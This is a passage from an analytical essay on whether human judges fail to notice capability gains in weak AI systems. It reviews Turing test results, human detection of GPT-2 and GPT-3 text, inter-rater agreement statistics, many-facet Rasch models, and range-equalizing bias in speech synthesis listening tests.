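The columns use different judges and rules, so small differences between them mean little. But ELIZA tied with much stronger systems in two separate studies, and not simply because every system scored near zero. ELIZA scored 22%, and some language models scored lower, including GPT-4, which passed in 6% of games with its worst prompt.

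### Seeming human is a separate skill

One reply is that a Turing test measures impersonation, and a system can be excellent at many things but poor at that. *Learning to Play* (2026) makes the general objection that the test shows whether people think a computer behaves like a human, but some human behaviour is unintelligent and some intelligent behaviour is inhuman. For example, a computer that does long sums instantly is likely to fail.

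The results strongly support the reply. The same model, GPT-4.5, passed 36% of the time without a persona and 73% with one. GPT-4o passed 77% of the time with a persona in an earlier two-party test, compared with 21% without one in the three-party study. In the 2023 study, Jones and Bergen lowered only the randomness setting for one GPT-4 prompt, and the pass rate fell from 50% to 30%. *Who are you?* (2026) reviews these experiments and calls the effect "strongly prompt-dependent".

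Some changes that helped a model pass would count as defects in most other settings. Telling models to make more spelling and grammar mistakes generally raised their pass rates. The best prompt of 2023 also told GPT-4 that it was bad at maths and not very knowledgeable, so a judge who tested its knowledge would have seen it pretend to know less than it did. Few judges did much testing anyway; in the five-minute games of 2026, they asked about knowledge or reasoning 12% of the time and made small talk 61% of the time. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models were winning because they made mistakes as a person would.

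Judges also rely on misleading clues. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a Turing test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2, expecting the model to struggle with a language less common in its training data. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on linguistic clues did worse than chance, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. Those who asked about memories and tastes, or tested for known weaknesses of language models, did somewhat better.

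So the tie between ELIZA and GPT-3.5 is poor evidence that judges found the two equally capable, and the judges' own explanations weaken it further. In the 2024 experiment, people who correctly identified ELIZA mostly complained of unnatural replies and a failure to follow the conversation. The usual complaints about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were a forced persona, too much informality or a lack of personality. The judges evidently noticed the difference, and failing to follow a conversation is a worse conversational fault than trying too hard to be casual.

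Some judges counted ELIZA's weakness in its favour. In 2023, a few thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI model and concluded that they were talking to a person. In 2026, others chose it because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. These judges expected a modern chatbot to be fluent and polite, and they gave ELIZA a higher score because they could see that it was different. They couldn't have done this if all weak systems looked the same to them.

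The strict version of categorical perception therefore looks false for chatbots. ELIZA and GPT-3.5 had pass rates of 22% and 20%. If judges kept only the label "human" or "not human", the formula from the speech experiments predicts that they would match a third conversation to the right program 50.02% of the time, almost exactly chance. Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but judges describe such different faults in the two programs that it is hard to believe they would be guessing.

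Even so, asking whether a machine could pass for a person would have shown no progress between ELIZA and GPT-3.5 in the 2023 study. Some researchers have avoided the problem with this yes-or-no question by asking instead whether a chatbot's replies make sense and are specific.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Written passages allow a slightly cleaner comparison because the model doesn't have to maintain a persona. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 online workers to read five short texts each and say whether a person or a machine had written each one. The texts were stories, local news articles and recipes. Each reader saw human writing mixed with output from either GPT-2 or the much larger GPT-3. Both models got the same kind of prompt, with three human examples.

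Readers identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. Their verdicts did register the improvement, then, although no individual reader compared the two models. How much they registered depended on the kind of text:

| Kind of text | GPT-2 output taken for human | GPT-3 output taken for human |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 44% | 64% |
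| News | 53% | 63% |
| Recipes | 60% | 66% |

Based on how often readers recognised machine text, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 raised the share that passed as human by 20 percentage points for stories and 6 for recipes. Categorical perception could explain this difference, because GPT-2's recipes already passed as human most of the time, while its stories didn't. But recipes are also formulaic, so GPT-3's may not have been much better than GPT-2's. Clark and colleagues had no independent measure of quality for each kind of text, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

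GPT-2 was also not very weak by this test. Readers judged its writing to be human about half the time, compared with roughly two-thirds for real human writing. The study therefore tests a system near the boundary between "human" and "not human", but no very weak systems.

It does show that people can have an out-of-date idea of where the boundary between human and machine writing is. Readers explained their verdicts mostly by grammar, spelling and style, which GPT-3 had largely mastered. One wrote that "Usually AI has terrible grammer". Others read GPT-3's story about a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son, and thought a machine couldn't have written it. Clark and colleagues concluded that readers systematically underestimated the models.

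That is an error about what machines can do, and a reader can make it while seeing every difference in the text. It might still hide progress, because a reader who expects machine text to be full of mistakes will attribute clean text to a person and give the machine no credit.

Teaching people the category helped less than Goldstone's experiments might suggest. Clark and colleagues gave new readers either written instructions, three practice texts with explanations, or three pairs of human and machine texts to compare. Accuracy on GPT-3 rose to 52%, 55% and 53% respectively. Only the practice texts reliably improved accuracy overall, and no method did so for any single kind of text. The practice did shift readers' attention toward content, and the share of their comments about it doubled to 50%. But three examples are very little practice compared with Goldstone's experiments, where participants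 sorted squares over and over. Judges in the 2023 Turing test also improved as they played more games.

### Judges miss things near human level too

If judges discriminate best at the boundary, they should use most of the information available to them there. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues tested something close to this in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026). People and AI models answered questions about short stories that involved irony, deception or misunderstanding. Judges then read a human answer and an AI answer about the same story, one after the other. Some judges had to pick the human's answer, and others the AI's. More than 3,800 people served as judges across the experiments.

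Zhao and colleagues reported sensitivity as d′, which is built like the discriminability defined earlier, so a value of 0 means guessing.

| Task | GPT-4 answers | GPT-5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| People picking the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People picking the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |

GPT-5's answers had not become nearly as similar to human answers as the drop in the judges' performance suggests. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy, and from GPT-5's with 93%. When GPT-5 acted as the judge, it reached a d′ of about 2 in both tasks.

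People were therefore overlooking clear differences in text that was close to human. Length had helped them recognize GPT-4's answers. GPT-5's answers were closer to human length, and people made only modest use of the remaining clues, such as denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Frequent chatbot users were better at picking out the AI answer, so experience may help somewhat.

Denser punctuation doesn't make an answer better or worse, so these judges didn't miss a gain in capability. But their results count against the idea that judges become alert to every difference once a system reaches the human boundary. The judges ignored evidence that a simple program could use, in the region where categorical perception predicts the sharpest judgement.

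## Is disagreement among judges enough to hide real gains?

Weber's law and categorical perception both concern what a typical judge perceives. But judges also disagree with each other, and some translation judges contradict their own earlier verdicts. If ratings vary widely enough, a study can miss a real improvement even though its judges perceive it reasonably well. This could happen as easily with strong systems as with weak ones, unless judges disagree more about the weak ones.

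### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is how often two judges give the same mark. But judges who give nearly everything the same mark will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two judges call each of 100 translations "good" or "bad" and agree on 92 of them. If each judge calls half of the translations good, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is 0.84. If each judge calls 95 of them bad, they would agree on about 90 by chance, and kappa is 0.16. A batch of uniformly weak translations could easily produce the lower figure.

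The same thing happens when nearly everything gets a high mark. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, analysed ratings of news summaries on seven-point scales. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.31 for coherence. They attribute such low values to skewed ratings, since most raters rarely used the lower marks.

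Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but works with any number of judges and allows missing ratings. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated. Let B be the variance between items and W the variance among different judges' ratings of the same item. Then

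ICC = B / (B + W)

If B and W are both 1, the ICC is 0.5. If we then keep only weak systems that differ little from each other, so that B falls to 0.1, the ICC drops to 0.09, even though the judges are as consistent as before.

*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) showed that an ICC of zero can be misleading when weaker proposals are left out. An earlier study of 25 grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had found an ICC of zero, and other writers cited it as evidence that peer review is arbitrary. But all 25 proposals had won funding, which put them in roughly the top 18%. In a sample of 2,076 NIH proposals of all qualities, the ICC for a single reviewer was 0.34. When Erosheva and colleagues kept only the top two-thirds of that sample, the ICC fell to zero.

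An ICC of 0.34 is typical of such judgements, though not high. A meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal peer review, cited in *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014), found the same average. Averaging several ratings raises the ICC, because the ICC of the mean of n ratings is B / (B + W/n). With three reviewers, the NIH figure rises from 0.34 to 0.61.

High agreement can also mislead, because judges can agree closely on ratings that do not measure steady steps in anything. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for features of hate speech. On the question about violence, agreement was high (alpha = 0.76), but the five possible answers did not work as a proper scale because the thresholds between them were out of order.

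### Only noise averages out

Discriminability is R′(θ)/σ(θ). Disagreement among judges increases the spread σ, and compression reduces the slope R′. Either one makes a gain harder to detect, by an amount we can calculate.

Suppose different judges rate two systems, and researchers use the usual test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference if there is one. If D is the true difference between the mean ratings, the number of ratings needed per system is

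n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / D²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 from the 80% power. With a spread of 1 point and a difference of 0.2, the formula gives 392, or about 400.

| Situation | Difference | Spread | Ratings per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 0.2 | 1 | about 400 |
| Compression halves the difference | 0.1 | 1 | about 1,600 |
| Judges disagree twice as much | 0.2 | 2 | about 1,600 |
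| Both | 0.1 | 2 | about 6,300 |

Compression and extra noise require the same number of ratings here, but they lead to different estimates of the gain. As ratings accumulate, the measured difference approaches the full 0.2 with noisy judges, but only 0.1 with judges who compress the scale. In the second case, the researchers will know that the system improved but will think it improved half as much as it did. If compression is complete, so that both systems get the same mean rating, no number of ratings will reveal the gain.

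Disagreement among judges also can't explain why people would miss gains specifically in weak systems unless judges disagree more about those systems. Equal disagreement at every level would make a gain of a given size equally hard to detect at every level. If the standard deviation of ratings were 1.5 points for weak systems and 1 point for strong ones, a study of weak systems would need 2.25 times as many ratings to detect the same difference.

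Some of the disagreement among judges comes from rater severity, a judge's tendency to mark everything lower or higher than others do. Severity cancels out of the comparison if every judge rates both systems. If it accounts for half of the variance in the first row of the table, about 200 judges who each rate both systems can detect the difference, while separate groups would need 400 ratings of each system.

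An ordinary user who tries both systems is equally harsh on both, so differences in harshness between people don't affect the comparison. If the systems' average ratings differ by 0.2 and judges' ratings have a spread of 1, a random judge's rating of the better system is higher than another judge's rating of the worse one only 56% of the time. A single person comparing the two may well do better than that. Disagreement between people therefore better explains why small studies miss gains than why individuals do.

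### Too few listeners

Many studies have used few judges. *Are we using enough listeners?* (Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter, 2015) surveyed the listening tests of synthetic speech in papers from Interspeech 2014, a major speech conference. More than 60% used fewer than about 20 listeners, and around 40% used ten or fewer.

Wester and colleagues reanalysed the Blizzard Challenge 2013, a competition in which listeners rated ten synthetic voices and one natural voice. Each listener rated most voices five times for naturalness. They repeatedly drew smaller groups of listeners from the full data and counted how many of the 55 possible pairs of voices differed significantly. The count became stable only with more than 30 listeners. They recommended at least 30 listeners and 150 ratings for each mean opinion score.

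If ten listeners each rate a voice five times, the voice gets 50 ratings. Assuming a spread of 1 point and independent ratings, the power formula shows that a difference must be at least 0.56 points on the five-point scale for the panel to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 150 ratings, the smallest such difference is 0.32, so even a study that followed the recommendation could easily miss a gain of 0.2.

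Adding listeners may not help much if they are the wrong kind. For a given number of listeners, online volunteers using uncontrolled equipment found the fewest significant differences between voices. Speech experts found many, but their ranking of the voices matched the overall ranking less closely than the ranking by paid listeners in soundproof booths did.

Wester and colleagues pooled all pairs of voices, so their results don't show whether small panels miss more differences among the worst voices. Changes in panel size could still make early progress look like stagnation. In their survey, every study with more than 50 listeners recruited them through online crowdsourcing. If researchers tested early, weak systems with small panels and later, stronger ones with large panels, they would have missed more of the early gains even if listeners were equally sensitive throughout.

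### Which judging habits could compress the low end?

Researchers in educational testing have long studied judges' systematic habits, which they call rater effects. Severity, the most familiar, lowers every mark equally and preserves the differences between systems unless some marks hit the bottom of the scale. Suppose most judges give three systems marks of 2, 3 and 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. A judge who is two points harsher would give 0, 1 and 2 if the scale allowed it, but has to give 1, 1 and 2, so the difference between the two weakest systems disappears.

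In *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment*, Wang, Wu and Qiu (2025) model judges who only pass or fail each piece of work. They assume that the chance of a pass, p, depends on the student's ability minus the judge's severity and the difficulty of the task. As ability increases, p rises at a rate of p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half. So the more lenient the judge, the weaker the students they are best at telling apart.

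Dividing that slope by the spread of pass/fail marks, √(p(1 − p)), gives a discriminability of √(p(1 − p)) per unit of ability. This is 0.5 for work that passes half the time and about 0.22 for work that passes 5% of the time. People who count an AI system as a success only when it matches a competent person are setting a high pass mark, so under this model they should be poor at telling weak systems apart. Wang and colleagues did not test this on weak AI systems.

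Central tendency is the habit of giving mostly middling marks, which Jin and Eckes (2022) describe as making scores vary less than the quality of the work does. It compresses scores at both ends of the scale, so it can't explain a problem that affects only weak systems. It may also leave discriminability unchanged, because judges who all give middling marks tend to disagree less.

Restricted use of the scale could compress scores only at the low end, if judges avoid just the worst marks. The grant reviewers studied by Erosheva and colleagues behaved somewhat like this, readily giving the best possible score but reluctant to give the worst. They may have been polite, or there may have been few terrible proposals. Range-equalizing bias, the tendency to use the whole scale however narrow the range of quality, would instead spread out the marks of weak systems when no stronger systems are judged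 alongside them.

A halo effect occurs when a judge's general impression influences the marks for separate qualities. A reader who finds a translation dreadful may give it low marks for accuracy, grammar and style, even after its accuracy has improved. That could hide gains in weak systems that improve in one respect at a time, though a good general impression could equally hide gains in strong systems. Asking about one quality at a time may reduce the effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that AI judges of student essays showed about half as much halo when they scored each quality in a separate request.

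Sunkavalli also looked for compression directly by comparing 12 AI judges' scores with human scores for the same essays. On a Brazilian exam marked out of 1,000, the AI judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points higher than the human markers did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Much of this apparent compression may be regression to the mean. Some essays land in the bottom fifth because of bad luck or an unusually harsh marker, and almost any second score will be higher.

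English essays with two independent human scores allowed a better test. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one human score and compared the AI scores with the other human score. The compression remained in two sets of essays, was absent in a third and reversed in the fourth, so whether judges compress a scale depends on the task. Averaging repeated scores from the same AI judge made the results more stable but not more accurate.

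### Correcting for a severe judge

The usual remedy for severity is the many-facet Rasch model, one of the item response theory models, which infer a hidden quality from many separate marks. It starts from the chance that a judge gives mark k instead of the next mark down:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = q − d − s − tₖ

- Pₖ is the probability of mark k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the mark below it.
- q is the quality of the output.
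- d is the difficulty of the criterion. Good marks for accuracy may be harder to get than good marks for fluency.
- s is the judge's severity.
- tₖ is the threshold for mark k, or how hard it is to reach that mark from the one below.

All the terms are in logits, the unit of log-odds. Software estimates them together from the full set of ratings.

This invented example has only two marks, "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and sets d and t to 0. Ana and Ben first judge the same batch of outputs, all of about equal quality. Ana accepts 50% and Ben 27%. The log-odds of acceptance are 0 for Ana and about −1 for Ben, so Ben is about 1 logit more severe. Ben then accepts 40% of system A's outputs and Ana accepts 50% of system B's, so B is ahead on the raw figures.

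If we set Ana's severity to 0, B's quality is 0. The log-odds of Ben's 40% are −0.41, so A's quality is −0.41 + 1, or 0.59. A is the better system, and Ana would have accepted about 64% of its outputs. We can make this correction only because both judges marked the same batch; without some overlap, we couldn't tell whether Ben was harsh or had been given bad outputs.

The model can also undo some of the compression at the ends of a scale. A rise in acceptance from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 logits, while a rise from 50% to 52% adds only 0.08. But the model's estimates, like mean ratings, come from the judges' marks, so they can't serve as the outside measure of capability.

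The standard model also makes strong assumptions. Eckes and Jin (2021) point out that a widely used version models judges' severity directly but not their central tendency. It also assumes that all judges are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) relaxes that assumption and allows a judge's verdict to depend on the quality of the previous case, as it might when a mediocre answer follows a terrible one.

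Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to OpenAI's data, in which 15 trained raters scored news summaries written by people and AI models. The raw averages put a model called T5 ahead of the other trained models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. Models not trained to summarise stayed near the bottom either way.

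The new ranking at the top is doubtful. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so differences in their severity should largely cancel out when the systems' raw averages are compared. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a joint model, so they fitted the model to each system's ratings separately. Some of the change in ranking may come from comparing the resulting scales. They present the analysis as a proof of concept.

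Other studies from 2026 treat AI models as raters. Sunkavalli found that, on average, the most lenient of the 12 AI judges scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human marks, and the harshest scored them 189 points below. Yet all 12 judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), because correlation ignores severity. Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine of their models flagged hateful features more readily than the median human. By contrast, *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch analysis of English assessments, reports that an AI rater was about as severe as the human expert.

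Correcting for severity doesn't remove every difference between groups of judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate Rasch models to the ratings that 8 people and 17 AI judges gave 1,600 summaries. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37, but at 0.69 when the comparison included just the three human experts and the larger AI models. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from less skilled judges. A panel of novices might therefore miss gains that experts would see, whatever the level of the system.

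### Do examiners disagree more about weak work?

If disagreement explains why people miss gains in weak systems, judges should be less consistent when marking weak work than strong work. Exams are a good way to check this because examiners mark work across a wide range of ability. The evidence is limited and mixed.

In a study of paired speaking tests, Youn found that raters showed bias more often towards low-level examinees. A rater was biased if they were harsher or more lenient with an examinee than their usual severity would predict. The claim depends on this kind of extra noise at the low end.

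Barkaoui and Woodworth compared human and automated scores for essays that 48 learners wrote before and after a period of English study. For some features of the writing, the two scores tended to match better on the later essays. If the learners had improved, this suggests that weaker essays are harder to score consistently. But the inconsistency could come from the scoring program instead of the human raters, and a wider range of quality in the later essays would also produce a better match.

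The largest dataset, from *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), is harder to interpret. It contains 644,670 marks that 1,329 raters gave to short answers from US school tests. Experts had already scored the same answers, so the study could measure each rater's errors. Accuracy depended much more on which answer was marked than on who marked it, so some answers are harder to judge. The study cites earlier research by Wolfe and colleagues, which found that short essays and essays with a varied vocabulary were easier to score accurately. Weak essays are often short, which should make them easier to mark, but they also tend to repeat words, which should make them harder.

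Grant review gives some evidence against the claim. Erosheva and colleagues found that the ICC was zero in the better half of the NIH proposals and above zero in the worse half, so reviewers agreed more about differences among poor proposals than among good ones. The comparison is limited because the proposals were sorted by the reviewers' own average scores, and the worse half may simply have covered a wider range of quality. Even so, the ICC in the worse half would not have been above zero if reviewers had seen all poor proposals as equally poor.

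## Do weak systems' ratings bunch together once better systems are heard?

A judge's ratings also depend on what else the judge has heard. A synthetic voice that sounds acceptable among poor ones may sound bad next to a good one. If hearing better systems pushes all the weak ones' ratings towards the bottom of the scale, people may stop noticing differences between weak systems that they noticed before. Speech synthesis is a good field for testing this because researchers have kept recordings of old voices and can play them to new listeners.

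### Stretching the scale

The psychologist Allen Parducci developed range–frequency theory in the mid-1960s to explain how context affects ratings. According to the theory, people compromise between two habits. They fit the scale to the range of items they are rating, giving the worst the lowest mark and the best the highest. They also try to use each mark about equally often, so an item's mark depends on how many of the others it beats.

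Let s be the quality of one item as the judge perceives it, and let min and max be the qualities of the worst and best items in the set. If there are n items and this one beats b of them, then

J = w·(s − min)/(max − min) + (1 − w)·b/(n − 1)

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on range as opposed to rank. J runs from 0 to 1, so a rating on a five-point scale is 1 + 4J.

Suppose listeners rate four weak voices, with qualities of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and that range and rank count equally (w = 0.5). Other listeners rate the same four voices mixed with four strong ones:

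| Quality of the voice | Rating among the weak voices only | Rating among all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 70 | | 3.5 |
| 80 | | 4.0 |
| 90 | | 4.5 |
| 100 | | 5.0 |

The best weak voice's rating falls by half, and the gap between neighbouring weak voices shrinks from 1.33 points to 0.51. If individual ratings vary as much as before, a study needs about seven times as many ratings to detect the smaller gap.

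But the strong voices are just as close together as the weak ones. According to the theory, listeners who heard only the four strong voices would rate them 1.0, 2.3, 3.7 and 5.0, exactly as the other listeners rated the weak voices on their own. A field that replaced its four weak voices with the four strong ones would then appear to have made no progress. Comparing scores from separate tests can therefore hide gains at any level of capability.

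Audio researchers call the stretching habit range-equalizing bias, and *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)* describes it as prevalent in tests of audio and speech. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, give a possible example. Published mean opinion scores for the speech synthesiser Tacotron 2 fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The studies used different listeners, sentences and training data, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but part of the fall may have occurred because researchers were by then testing Tacotron 2 alongside better voices.

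### When weak voices lose more than strong ones

Range alone compresses the whole scale evenly, but rank makes the compression uneven because an improvement that overtakes many rivals raises a rating more than one that overtakes few. For example, two weak voices might have quality levels of 10 and 30, and seven strong ones 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100. With range and rank weighted equally, as before, the 20-unit step from 10 to 30 adds 0.7 points, while the same-sized step from 70 to 90 adds 1.4.

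Outside the laboratory, people may judge a machine against everything they have heard and read, most of it competent human work. If so, Parducci's range–frequency theory, like the efficient-coding theory, predicts that they will systematically miss capability gains in systems below human level. But Parducci's theory is about the items a judge has in mind for a particular judgement, and it's a guess that a lifetime of listening to people affects ratings in the same way as a set of samples in an experiment.

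The other systems in a test can affect how well judges tell two systems apart, as well as the average marks they give. When people sort squares into two size categories, they tell the same two squares apart more reliably if the range of sizes is narrower, or if more of the other squares are close to them in size. So adding strong systems could make judges worse at telling weak ones apart, and adding more weak systems could make them better at it.

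### Three voices from 2013

Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, ran an experiment close to the eight-voice example with real listeners. They took the best voice from each of three older synthesis technologies in the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, the contest whose data Wester and colleagues had reanalysed. New listeners rated the naturalness of these voices alongside four modern neural-network systems. They rated the modern voices as more natural than the old ones, but less natural than a human voice. The old voices scored one point lower than they had in 2013.

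Cooper and Yamagishi report that the old voices kept their order, but two that had differed significantly in 2013 no longer did. They take this as a sign that the better voices had narrowed the difference between the two.

The fall of a full point is hard to dismiss. The loss of a significant difference is much weaker evidence, because it concerns only one pair of voices, and a difference can stop being significant by chance or because fewer people rated the pair.

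The reason the scores fell is also less clear than it looks. Human speech was the best voice in both 2013 and the re-run, so the modern systems can't have raised the top of the range much. But the re-run left out the weaker voices of 2013, so the old voices that remained went from being among the better voices in the test to being the worst. Suppose an old voice beat nine of the ten others in 2013 and only two of seven in the re-run. With equal weights, the change in rank alone would lower its predicted rating by 1.2 points.

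Or the listeners' expectations may have changed. *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) lists shifting expectations among the known weaknesses of such ratings, since what people call "excellent" changes as they get used to better systems. Listeners in 2022 had been talking to phones and smart speakers for years, and might have rated the 2013 voices lower even without a modern voice in the test.

*The Limits of the Mean Opinion Score for Speech Synthesis Evaluation* reports four later experiments in which the same researchers replicated and extended the 2013 contest. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from ADAPT, the research centre where two of them worked, reports that scores were sensitive to the presence of both lower-quality and higher-quality systems. That supports the explanation from context, because it means that the other systems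 in the test affect scores, in addition to the passage of time. It also means that bad voices can distort the scores of good ones.

### Zooming in on the best voices

Cooper and Yamagishi did the reverse and removed weak systems. They began with the 187 systems from their own earlier test, some of which were recordings of real people. They kept the top half by score, then roughly halved the number three more times, and ran a new listening test on each set. If a wide range of quality compresses differences in ratings, more pairs of voices should get significantly different ratings as the range narrows.

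| Voices in the test | Ratings per voice | Significant pairs among the top 11 (of 55) | Among the top 23 (of 253) | Among the top 46 (of 1,035) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 | 304 | 2 | 61 | 354 |
| 93 | 128 | 11 | 75 | 381 |
| 46 | 256 | 17 | 117 | 562 |
| 23 | 384 | 25 | 152 | |
| 11 | 384 | 25 | | |

Among the top 11 voices, the number of pairs that differed significantly rose from 2 to 25. More ratings can't explain the start of that rise, because the 93-voice test had fewer than half as many ratings per voice as the original and still showed more significant differences at the top.

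However, the listeners had changed too. The original panel was Japanese, while the new panels were native speakers of English, the language of the recordings, and may have heard finer differences in the speech. Cooper and Yamagishi had also chosen the top 11 for their high scores in the first test, so their scores in that test were bound to be close together.

From the 93-voice test onwards, the listeners are comparable, but the number of ratings triples as the range narrows. More ratings reveal more differences whatever the context. Only the last two tests have equal numbers of ratings, and both found 25 pairs. Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that listeners may have found every audible difference by then. It could also be that narrowing the range had less effect than the table suggests.

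Another problem is that Cooper and Yamagishi used the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each pair when a study compares more pairs. The 187 voices make 17,391 pairs, and the 11 voices make 55. If the correction covered every pair in each test, the same two voices had to differ far more clearly in the widest test to count as significantly different. They don't say how many pairs it covered.

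One voice from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge fell by 1.28 points, from about 4.1 in the original test to about 2.8 when it was the worst of the top 11. No recording by any of those 11 voices had received a 1 in the original test, but many did once listeners heard nothing worse. Listeners still gave high marks more often than low ones, so they hadn't completely reset their standards. The largest fall in each test didn't grow steadily as the range narrowed. It was 1.05 points in the 93-voice test, then 1.11, 0.89 and 1.28 in the next three.

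Five of the top 11 voices were natural human speech, although Cooper and Yamagishi told listeners that every voice was computer-generated. So the wide range apparently compressed the ratings of voices at or near human level. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that differences disappear among weak systems in particular.

### Could listeners still tell the weak voices apart?

The original test is better evidence on weak voices than the zoomed-in tests are. In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021), 304 listeners each heard one recording from each of the 187 systems. The recordings came mostly from speech synthesis contests held between 2008 and 2020, along with contests in voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. Every listener therefore heard the weakest voices alongside real people, which is when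 range–frequency theory predicts that weak voices' ratings will bunch together.

According to the published counts, 13,068 of the 17,391 pairs of voices differed significantly, including 2,400 pairs within the better half. Another 8,742 pairs combined a voice from the better half with one from the worse half. Even if all of those differed, at least 1,926 of the 4,371 pairs within the worse half must have differed too. That is 44%, compared with 56% in the better half. The true share for the worse half is almost certainly higher, because voices just above and just below the middle would rarely differ significantly.

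Listeners could distinguish many of the weak voices while hearing much better ones. The five worst systems, all voice conversion systems, did not differ significantly from each other, but neither did the five best synthetic voices. Listeners also tended to agree most about natural speech and the worst systems, which makes small differences at both extremes easier to detect.

Ratings alone can't show how large the steps in capability were. The worse half may have covered a much wider range of real quality than the better half, in which case the same share of significant pairs would mean that listeners were less sensitive to differences among the worse systems.

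Cooper and Yamagishi also compared their new scores with those the same systems had received in their original contests. Within each contest, the correlation between old and new scores was between 0.91 and 0.99, even though the listeners, the year and the surrounding voices had changed. The scores themselves were less stable, typically differing by 0.09 to 0.77 points depending on the contest.

That is good evidence that context rarely reorders systems that differ clearly, but poor evidence that the gaps between them stay the same size. Suppose six systems originally scored 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, and a new panel gives them 1.5, 1.63, 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 and 3.25. The gaps between the three weakest have shrunk to a quarter of their former size, yet the correlation between the two sets of scores is still 0.97.

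High correlations also depend on a wide range of quality, as agreement among grant reviewers did. For the top 11 voices, the rank correlation with the original scores was 0.83 in the 93-voice test but only 0.31 when listeners heard those 11 alone. The two pairs that had differed significantly in the original test kept their order, and only voices that the original listeners hadn't reliably separated swapped places.

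### Nobody has zoomed in on the bottom

In 2023 Cooper and Yamagishi planned to repeat the experiment on low-quality and middling voices, but no such test seems to have appeared since. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reused the zoomed-in ratings for a contest between programs that predict listeners' scores, but again only for the better voices, because those are the ones researchers now need to compare.

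Newer test methods are designed to control the context instead. In MUSHRA, a standard audio test, listeners compare several systems with a clean recording (the reference) and a deliberately poor one (the anchor). Lechler and Balić had listeners rate one system at a time against a fixed reference and anchor, so other systems could not affect its score. Lechler and Wojcicki (2026), in *Test Battery for Opus ML Codec Extensions*, propose this method for testing codecs, programs that compress speech for transmission, and cite the 2023 experiment as a reason.

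Even a fixed context affects the ratings. When Lechler and Balić replaced their anchor with a better one, the scores of four good codecs fell, and the differences between three of them became clearer. The difference between the top two shrank, probably because the clean reference made both sound flawed. One codec also overtook another when the anchor changed, which they could not explain. The choice of anchor would matter at least as much for weak systems, because a system much worse than the anchor has hardly any room on the scale to show improvement.

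In *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper (2025) recommends comparing pairs directly as a more sensitive alternative to mean opinion scores. Cooper and Yamagishi had earlier described this as the extreme case of zooming in, because it narrows the range to just two voices.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run with the existing recordings. One panel would rate the weakest 46 voices alone, and another from the same population would rate them among all 187, with the same number of ratings per voice. Two more panels would do the same with the strongest 46. If removing the other voices revealed about as many new differences among the strongest voices as among the weakest, context would compress ratings of strong and weak systems to a similar degree.

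The researchers would still need an independent measure of how far apart the voices are. They could use the rhyme test in Lechler and Wojcicki's battery, in which listeners hear a word and choose between two that differ by a single sound, so each answer is right or wrong. But intelligibility and quality can rank systems differently. In their example results, an older codec scored 24 out of 100 for quality and 86 for intelligibility, while an experimental one scored 41 and 81. Which codec is weaker depends on whether the developer was trying to improve quality or intelligibility.

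## When weak systems really improved, did judges notice?

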